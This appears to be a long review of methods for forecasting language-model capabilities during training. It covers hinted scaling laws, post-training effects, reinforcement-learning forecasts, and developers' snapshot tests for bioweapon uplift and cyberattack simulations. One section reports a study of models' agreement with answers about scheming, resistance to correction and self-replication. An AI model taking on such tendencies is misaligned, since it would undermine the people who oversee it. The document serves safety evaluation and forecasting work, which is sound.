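- **Logit mixing** brings in a stronger model, the teacher, at every token. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the method adds H times the teacher's logits to the tested model's own.

Suppose the next token should be "60" and the only other candidate is "17". The tested model gives them logits of 1 and 2, so "17" has a probability of 73%. The teacher's logits are 5 and 1. Logit mixing with H = 0.5 adds half of the teacher's logits to the tested model's, which gives 3.5 and 2.5, so "60" now has a probability of 73%.

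The solutions for truncation and masking leave out the final answer, so the model can't copy it. With masking at H = 0.5, Delphi models trained with as little as 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7% on GSM8K. Without hints, scores stayed near zero up to 10²² FLOP.

Accuracy rose smoothly with both the hint and the compute, and one formula could describe both:

accuracy = max(F, b + (a − b)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

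Here C is the base-10 logarithm of compute and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the logistic mapping. F is the minimum accuracy, a and b are the upper and lower limits of the curve, and the three β constants are fitted. Because the terms for help and compute are added inside σ, one can replace the other at a fixed rate. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6, half a solution adds 3 to the sum, the same as a hundredfold increase in compute. A model trained on 10²⁰ FLOP would then score as well with half the solution as a model trained on 10²² FLOP without it. To predict a large model's score without help, the forecaster fits the formula to small models at many hint levels and sets H to zero.

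The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A logit-mixing law predicted this score to within 3 points when fitted only to models trained on at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. The standard law, which uses a logistic curve to predict unhinted accuracy from compute, was 13 points too low when fitted to the same models and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOP.

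One figure caption in the paper says that the standard law overshoots, which seems to contradict this. The caption describes a different fit, to only the three smallest models, each trained on less than 1/5,000 of the target's compute. Both results can be right, because near-zero scores leave the curve almost free to go anywhere. A simple calculation shows how free. It takes a logistic curve with limits of 0 and 100%, fits it to two models' scores, and extends it to 10²³ FLOP:

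| Score at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Score at 10²⁰ FLOP | Forecast at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 29.8% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 57.8% |

Every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% without hints, so tiny differences in those scores determine whether the standard law predicts a value far below the target or far above it.

The team also tested Marin's two-step approach, which uses compute to predict bits per byte on the solutions, then uses bits per byte to predict accuracy. Fitted only to small Delphi models, it predicted a score near zero and was off by 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven stronger outside models fixed the second step, but small errors in the predicted bits per byte still produced large errors in accuracy when the fit stopped well short of the target. A developer training the most capable model so far would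 also have no stronger models to add.

Across the Delphi ladder and four families of post-trained models, the median error of the hinted laws was 4.3 points, against 21 for the standard law. The other benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. For the post-trained families, the researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5, where a standard law fitted to the two smallest models predicted a score near 100% for a model that got 12%. The averaged hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

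The method is less reliable than the medians suggest. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high, so their average is more accurate because the errors happen to cancel. Random variation between runs also affects the forecasts. The logit-mixing forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points across nine choices of fitting set, but 10.2 points when the researchers used only the original Delphi models, most of them trained with a single random seed. Delphi is also the only true ladder of models with one data recipe.

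A hint can distinguish between models that all score zero without it only if the better models make better use of it. Suppose instead that the hint replaces the model's answer with the correct one in a fraction H of cases. Accuracy is then H + (1 − H) × the unhinted accuracy, so every model that scores zero without help scores H with it.

Hints can also help compare weak models. The researchers ranked seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME and measured each ranking's agreement with the true one by Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One truncated-hint answer per problem ranked the models about as well as five ordinary answers. Loss on the reference solutions ranked them less accurately, with a τ of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on a similar set for Humanity's Last Exam.

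Fine-tuning and hints are the only methods here designed to find an ability that no available model shows unaided. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested hints across finished models of different sizes, not on the checkpoints of one run, where the missing cooldown could distort estimates of how much compute a given amount of help is equivalent to. Hints need a verified solution to every problem. Logit mixing needs a stronger teacher with the same tokenizer, and on Delphi it also took roughly 240,000 sampled answers from each model. For dangerous abilities that involve long sequences of actions, a hint could replay the first part of a successful attempt and let the model finish. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this for tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, which they estimate cost $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt, but they have not tried it.

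## Does a forecast for the pretrained model hold after post-training?

A forecaster can predict a pretrained model's scores accurately and still be badly wrong about the finished model, because post-training adds abilities that pretraining loss does not measure. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer requests, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use methods that lead to a correct answer, often after thousands of tokens of reasoning. Developers can also connect the model to tools, such as a code interpreter, so that it can run a calculation instead of predicting the result token by token.

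The gain from post-training depends on the task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared pretrained models with the best post-trained models that used similar pretraining compute. The pretrained models scored close to the post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. They scored far below them on the hardest level of MATH and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

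Two pretrained models can also gain different amounts from the same post-training. According to *No Second Run* (2026), most models' scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data. Suppose model A scores 30 and gains 4 points with each doubling of the data, while model B scores 34 and gains 2. Their scores are equal after two doublings, and A leads 50 to 44 after five. The paper measured this rate for different models, not for checkpoints of one run, so it isn't clear whether the rate rises steadily during pretraining. It did track HumanEval scores through pretraining. Different ways of giving the test produced different scores, and the ranking of those ways changed from checkpoint to checkpoint.

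### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, each on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on every benchmark. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, which compares chat answers, and by about 2% on benchmarks such as ARC. It did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

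The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. In OLMo-1B it began after about 2.5 trillion tokens. That is more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, about a hundred times the compute-optimal amount. They did not see it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the earlier ones had been through less of the cooldown. That could have affected the comparison in either direction, since Yano and colleagues' results for models without a cooldown were the opposite of *EvoLM*'s. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each on a complete cosine schedule. They fine-tuned the 30-million-parameter models on six datasets and chose the best learning rate for each. As pretraining grew longer, the fine-tuned model's loss on general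 web text eventually got worse for four of the six datasets, and for two, its loss on the fine-tuning task got worse too.

They found a likely cause by adding random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. Early in pretraining the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, and later the sensitivity wins. They worked this out exactly for a two-layer linear network, which learns one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. In the simplest case, learning a feature of strength s changes the loss of the noisy network by

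change in loss = 2dγ²s − s²

where d is the width of the network and γ is the standard deviation of the noise. The new feature removes s² from the loss but gives the noise something more to damage. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, and learning one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. Once the remaining features are that weak, more pretraining makes the modified network worse. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage, but it also limits what the model can learn from the new data.

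Other researchers found a milder effect, in which longer pretraining stopped helping. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), chat models made from later checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with one made from the final checkpoint. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a larger difference. After the same post-training on mathematics, a checkpoint trained on 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and one trained on 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The researchers had used a suite of toy tests to pick the earlier checkpoint, which also did better than the final ones from pretraining and midtraining. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so one gap of this size is weak evidence, although the researchers also tried neighbouring checkpoints.

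### Which of two models will be better after fine-tuning?

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tried to predict which of two pretrained models of the same size would do better after fine-tuning, without predicting either model's score. They made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by varying the training objective, the data mix, and the filtering and labelling of the text, then fine-tuned every version on three groups of tasks. Predictions based on perplexity were wrong for more than 60% of the 1,225 possible pairs, which is worse than chance.

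They also trained a classifier on five signals from each pretrained model, including perplexity. This table gives the share of pairs that each method got right among models the classifier had not seen, averaged over 20 random splits:

| Signal | Everyday reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30.6% | 36.6% | 33.1% |
| Pretrained model's score on questions with documents, after five examples | 68.7% | 72.4% | 68.3% |
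| Classifier using all five signals | 75.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% |

The training objectives probably explain much of perplexity's failure. Some of the versions learned to fill in deleted stretches of text instead of predicting the next token. Such a model can have poor perplexity and still have learned a lot from its data. Perplexity on filling in deleted text was right for 61% to 70% of all the pairs. A developer whose candidate models all predict the next token shouldn't expect perplexity to be wrong this often. Zeng and colleagues note that lower perplexity goes with better fine-tuned results as models get larger.

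Even the classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time, mostly on pairs that finished close together. Larger differences are easier to predict. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), three pretrained models went through the same fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens, then scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Three signals from the pretrained models, including the loss on the decisive actions in recorded coding sessions, all gave the right order. There are only six ways to order three models, so this is a small test. The developers' own post-trained versions scored 7 to 10 points higher, in the same order, so the signals could rank the models but not determine their scores.

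In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) found that rankings from pretraining varied widely in how reliably they persisted after supervised fine-tuning.

### Loss and later scores, checkpoint by checkpoint

Zeng and colleagues compared different models, whereas a forecaster in the middle of a run has checkpoints of one model. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) followed a single model through pretraining, but they trained it on molecules written as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds. The model had 4.87 million parameters and learned to fill in hidden symbols over four passes through 42.4 billion tokens. They compared 17 checkpoints, including the untrained model, on 36 tasks that involve predicting a molecule's properties.

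One study fine-tuned the whole model on a task from each checkpoint, and separately trained only a simple final layer on top of the frozen model. The pretraining loss fell throughout, but the fine-tuned scores levelled off early and the frozen model's scores tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower pretraining loss went with a worse score from the frozen model.

Scores peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data, so repeated text can't be the whole explanation. Two other signals, based on the curvature of the loss and the direction of the gradients, did not solve the problem either. But when Sagawa and Kojima varied the size of the model, a lower loss usually went with better scores. Loss was therefore much more useful for comparing chemical models of different sizes than for comparing early and late checkpoints. Text has far more structure than strings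 of atoms, and language models have many more parameters, so the early peak may not occur in them. However, the usual test of a scaling law, which compares models of different sizes, would not reveal such a peak.

### Scores that mislead before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers works only if the model sometimes gives one. Suppose one model always solves two of ten problems and never solves the others, while another solves each problem 20% of the time. Both have a pass@1 (the success rate with a single attempt) of 20%. With 32 attempts per problem, the first model still solves two and the second almost certainly solves all ten. The second model therefore has correct answers to learn from on many more problems, despite having the same pass@1.

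*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes this stage for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that learned to use tools while reasoning. The researchers started reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the supervised fine-tuning examples. The runs from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints collapsed. The 16-pass checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the 8-pass one, so a developer who chose by that score would have picked a checkpoint whose reinforcement learning run collapsed.

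During reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another updates the weights, and small numerical differences keep them from giving a token exactly the same probability. This mismatch was about five times as large for the 16-pass model as for the 8-pass one. The researchers recommend choosing the checkpoint by its success over many attempts and by the length of its answers.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-Coder, a 3-billion-parameter coding model. They fine-tuned it for 1.0 to 5.8 passes over the training data, then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens the better ones. The best success rate with ten attempts fell from 0.806 to 0.481 as fine-tuning got longer. The checkpoint with the highest success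 rate on a single attempt was the worst starting point for GRPO with all three random seeds.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the method compares g attempts, the average variance of the rewards within a group is

variance = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

With eight attempts, this is 0.22 when p is 0.5 and 0.017 when p is 0.02. The method learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. Long fine-tuning makes a model's answers more alike, so more groups are like this. Aphale and Liu limit their claim to models whose answers have already lost most of their variety. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues also warn in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) that high scores after supervised fine-tuning can mislead.

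Tests run before reinforcement learning sometimes miss differences that appear after it. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained checkpoint and trained each on a different 500 million tokens, equal to between 0.1% and 1% of its earlier training data. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the six scored within about a point of one another on instruction-following, refusals and general ability. The same further post-training then produced very different results, whether it used reinforcement learning or training on preferences between answers. Developers often choose the last stretch of pretraining data late, so even a perfect evaluation of the checkpoint before that stretch could miss such a difference.

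One way to test whether a forecast holds is to post-train copies of the unfinished model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) does this with checkpoints from different points in pretraining, comparing reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone and the two in sequence. The number of attempts also matters when testing these copies. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that among checkpoints with similar pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt), success over many attempts better predicted results after reinforcement learning.

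If a developer has already post-trained a model, the results can help predict the effects of post-training it again. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* found that one post-trained version's gains on individual problems predicted another version's gains better than any signal from the pretrained model did. The median correlation between versions from different families was 0.50 for one pretrained model and 0.33 for the other, and the best-matched pairs reached 0.74 and 0.68. A new pretrained model has no post-trained version yet. A developer could make one by post-training a checkpoint partway through the pretraining run, but the study did not test whether its gains would resemble those of the finished model.

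### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning is itself a long training run, and a developer can try to forecast its end from its beginning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how well this works. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, the model answered 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and the researchers fitted this curve to the average pass rate:

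R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting level, and A is the plateau. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The researchers usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't yet follow the curve.

Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 predicted a plateau of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed it closely. A power law fitted to the same readings predicted a plateau of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. When they dropped the readings from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's plateau fell to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 0.645. They repeated a smaller run three times and the fitted plateau varied by at most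 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

This is a good result, but the runs were further along than the compute suggests. The published constants show how much of the total gain each model had made when the fitting stopped:

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain by then | Extended to (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
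| 8 billion parameters, large batch | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |

On the fitted curve, the pass rate of the longest run could rise by no more than about 0.03 in its second half. Unlike the power law, the forecast correctly showed that the curve would flatten, but it didn't have to infer a distant plateau from an early slope. After 5,000 GPU-hours the model had made only 21% of its gain, and all the fits of this curve that Khatri and colleagues report for the run extend to at least 50,000 GPU-hours.

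Early pass rates can also rank two runs in the wrong order. When the researchers raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the plateau rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but C_mid rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the run with the lower limit had made about 70% of its eventual gain and the other about 12%. A developer who compared pass rates at that point would have dropped the run with the higher plateau.

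The forecasts also depend on the training recipe staying stable. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the answers were cut off for length. A recipe based on GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted before the breakdown would not have predicted it, as with Marin's 32-billion-parameter pretraining run, but the rising share of cut-off answers was a useful warning.

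Forecasting the pass rate on held-out training problems is not enough to forecast benchmark scores. In runs with small batches, benchmark scores stopped improving while the pass rate kept rising. The pass rate's plateau also depends on the pretrained model. Scout's plateau was 0.710, and Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law linking the plateau to pretraining compute and model size, so a developer can't yet forecast the plateau from the pretraining run.

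Some later researchers prefer a simpler formula, because many runs end before the plateau comes into view:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

Here b is a fitted slope, C_ref is a reference amount of compute and R₀ is the pass rate there. Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both formulas fit the early part of a run almost perfectly. Their forecasts up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics and average scores, and less so for coding and planning. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a long improvement of this logarithmic kind in a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters. The simple formula must eventually fail, because a pass rate that starts at 0.40 and gains 0.05 with each doubling reaches 1.0 after twelve doublings and cannot go higher. The formula can be used to forecast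 the next doubling, but not where the gains will end.

### What post-training can reach for a given compute

A forecaster can also skip the details of any one recipe and look at what other developers have achieved. The hinted laws that van Adrichem and colleagues fitted to post-trained models need several sizes from the same family. Zhang and colleagues instead pooled more than 7,000 models from many families, released between 2022 and 2026, most of them from a public ranking of open models. For each benchmark they estimated an attainable score, meaning the level that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute fall below:

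q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute, σ is the S-shaped function from the logistic mapping, and y₀, L, a and β are fitted constants. They used the 98% level instead of the single best score because a few outliers would otherwise set the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimates were:

| Benchmark | Content | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
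| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest MATH problems | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

To see whether the estimates last, the researchers split the ranked models into four periods by date, ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. If nothing had changed, about 2% of the newer models should have scored above the curve. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share was within 2 percentage points of that target. That margin is wide for a 2% target, since a share of 4% would fall within it and still be twice the target.

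Accounting for compute reduced the error in this share only modestly. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points with the S-shaped curve and 3.6 points with a single attainable score for every level of compute. The test covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it shows that the curves held for newer models of familiar sizes but gives little evidence about models larger than any in the data.

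Too many newer models scored above the curve on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, where it happened mainly in the earliest comparison. Zhang and colleagues then tested models released up to March 2026 that were not in the ranking. The old curves still held for most benchmarks, but mathematics scores had shifted again, mostly among models with the most pretraining compute.

In a second fit, based on model size and release date, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. By the standard rule, pretraining a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. At that level, the compute curve gave an attainable mathematics score of 53.9%. The two fits aren't directly comparable, but their estimates differ by 40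 points for roughly the same amount of pretraining.

Pretrained models with more compute sometimes scored lower than those with less, while the attainable scores rose much more steadily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its score before post-training. Part of the steadiness probably comes from the method, because the upper edge of many post-trained models' scores is bound to be smoother than the scores of individual pretrained models. The edge also reflects only the post-training methods developers had already tried. For a developer worried about a dangerous ability, an attainable score is more useful than an average, but if the ability responds to new methods as mathematics did, the estimate could be far too low by the time post-training ends.

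## How have developers' own forecasts and mid-run tests turned out?

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who tried to predict the end of a finished run using only data from earlier in it. Developers have also published a few forecasts and tests of models that were still in training.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early forecast. Tuning such a large run by trial and error was not feasible, so OpenAI wanted a training method whose results it could predict from smaller models. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The forecast used the usual power law in compute with an irreducible loss.

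OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a scaling law to models that had each used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, with no measurements from GPT-4's own run. The forecast extrapolated across a compute ratio about 33 times as large as the one in Marin's registered Delphi forecast. OpenAI says the prediction was highly accurate, but it shows the match only on a graph, without a numerical error, and it withheld the model's size, training compute and data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the forecast missed by 0.1% or 1%, a difference that can be worth several points on a benchmark.

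OpenAI also registered a forecast for HumanEval before training finished, using only information available before training began. It fitted the forecast to models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The law has the same form as the direct power law that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted, with an exponent k on compute, but OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems, which gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

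Suppose a model with 1/1,000 of the compute has a pass rate of 10% by this measure. The forecast for the large model is 56% if k is 0.20 and 66% if k is 0.25. The forecast therefore requires a quite precise estimate of k from the small models.

A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method cannot forecast results on problems that the small models never solve, which is the case that matters most for a new dangerous ability.

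Performance on one task, Hindsight Neglect, fell instead of rising. The model sees examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 loses $89 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the player won. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models started at about the level of guessing and fell below it at around 10²² FLOP. Larger models can do worse on such tasks because they choose a tempting wrong answer more consistently.

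OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed this decline. A forecaster who extended the trend from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse than those models. If the task had measured a harmful ability, the forecast would have underestimated the danger.

OpenAI said that accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety, and that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before starting large training runs. Neither its GPT-4 forecasts, which were about code, nor Marin's registered forecasts, which are about loss, covered a dangerous ability.

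### Answers to questions about risk

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, applied scaling laws to questions about AI risk. They trained 255 models as part of the Marin project, 85 on each of three collections of text, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP per model. Their method compares two kinds of question by the ratio of the errors:

G(F) = E_treatment(F) / E_baseline(F) = γ·F^Δβ

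F is compute, E is the error or loss on each kind of question, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If Δβ is negative, the gap closes as models grow. On MMLU, for example, models trained on NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC at 10¹⁸ FLOP had a loss of 3.16 on humanities questions and 2.45 on science and mathematics questions, a ratio of 1.29. At 10²⁰ FLOP the losses were 1.61 and 1.56, a ratio of 1.03, so Δβ was about −0.05.

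For risk, the researchers used 154 sets of questions that language models had written for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They sorted these into five clusters and measured the average probability that each model gave to the risky answer. In three clusters (self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication), the probability rose with compute. In the other two, scheming and resistance to correction, it hardly moved or fell. These are the changes for each tenfold increase in compute, in percentage points:

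| Training text | Scheming | Resistance to correction |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages) | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages, partly rewritten) | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Held and colleagues conclude that adversarial tendencies do not seem to emerge from pretraining alone, while statements about capability and influence become more likely. The effects in the table are small. Even if the steepest slope held up to a run the size of Marin's current one, the probability would fall by less than 2 points.

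Extending it that far would also be unwise, because Marin's run takes about 25,000 times as much compute as the largest of these models, and the decline on Hindsight Neglect did not begin until about a hundred times their compute. The questions also measure what a model agrees with, not what it can do, so a model that is more likely to approve of copying itself may not know how to do it. Post-training can change both what a model agrees with and what it can do.

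### Tests on early snapshots

Developers can test for dangerous abilities on snapshots, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. They report the results in system cards, documents published alongside a model that describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests on many snapshots from different points in training, including versions without safety training, which are less likely to refuse a harmful request. The tests covered weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to work autonomously, and Anthropic generally repeated every test on every snapshot.

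Some snapshots did better on the weapons tests and others on the cyber or autonomy tests. To be cautious, Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in the report it used to decide which safeguards the models needed. It also considered the trend during training.

Using the highest score among several snapshots protects against a last snapshot that scores badly by chance, but it biases the estimate somewhat upward. If five snapshots are equally able and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. This method also doesn't account for gains made after the last test.

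The card includes a few comparisons between versions, but it mostly gives results for the released models, so readers can't see how each score changed during training. Anthropic tested versions without safety training on one long task about acquiring and designing a virus, expecting them to refuse less often. The final versions, which had safety training, scored higher, so the earlier versions' scores were not an upper limit.

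In another case, Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Claude because trials with people take time. Groups of 8 to 10 participants spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only basic internet resources.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (earlier snapshot) | 42% | 1.70 |
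| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. It says the Sonnet 4 snapshot was probably less capable than the final model, but that it did not expect further testing to change its conclusion. That seems reasonable, since the final Sonnet 4 would have had to raise the average to 70% to change that conclusion, and the average was lower than that even with the stronger Opus 4. Anthropic considered the Opus 4 result too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards and released the model with them.

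Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview says that early indications during training suggested very strong general capabilities. Anthropic therefore reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use an early version widely, the first time it had held such a review. The early version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026. Later testing showed a large jump in cyber capabilities, including finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners.

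The early signal correctly indicated the direction, but the card includes no predicted score to compare with the final one. Anthropic also says that late in its evaluation it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

### Two checkpoints of one model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two versions of Mythos Preview on the same simulated attacks. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial control systems.

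In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint. Anthropic also gave this checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

| Simulation | First checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None completed | 3 of 10 |

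Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. If chance alone divided the nine successes in the 20 runs between the two checkpoints, the split would be at least this uneven 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. The same test gives 21% for the Cooling Tower result, if the first checkpoint also had ten attempts there.

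Reliably detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 60% would take 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint. Even at van Adrichem and colleagues' lowest estimate for such attempts, testing each checkpoint would cost at least $120,000. Counting completed steps would give more information per attempt, since it distinguishes an attempt that stops at step 31 from one that stops at step 5.

Other tests do suggest that the newer version was better. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that an early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version released in April was much stronger. Epoch AI thinks some of the public disagreement about the model arose because people were comparing different versions. The index includes AISI's simulations, so it is not entirely independent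 evidence.

AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do. It does not say what training happened between the two checkpoints, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from more training, different data or a change of method.

### Trends from earlier models

A forecaster could also predict a dangerous ability from earlier models' results alone. AISI rates cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Its figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes, which six months of growth would raise to 27 minutes at the slower rate or 39 at the faster one.

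Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could not measure the limit of its ability well. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

This comes close to a forecast of a dangerous ability that researchers later checked against a model, and the forecast would have been too low. But AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, and it describes the February estimate as internal. Anthropic says the Claude 4 models confirmed trends it had noted in the system card for their predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, such as some improvement in people's performance on weapons-related tasks. That earlier warning gave a direction but no predicted score.

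### Rules on testing during training

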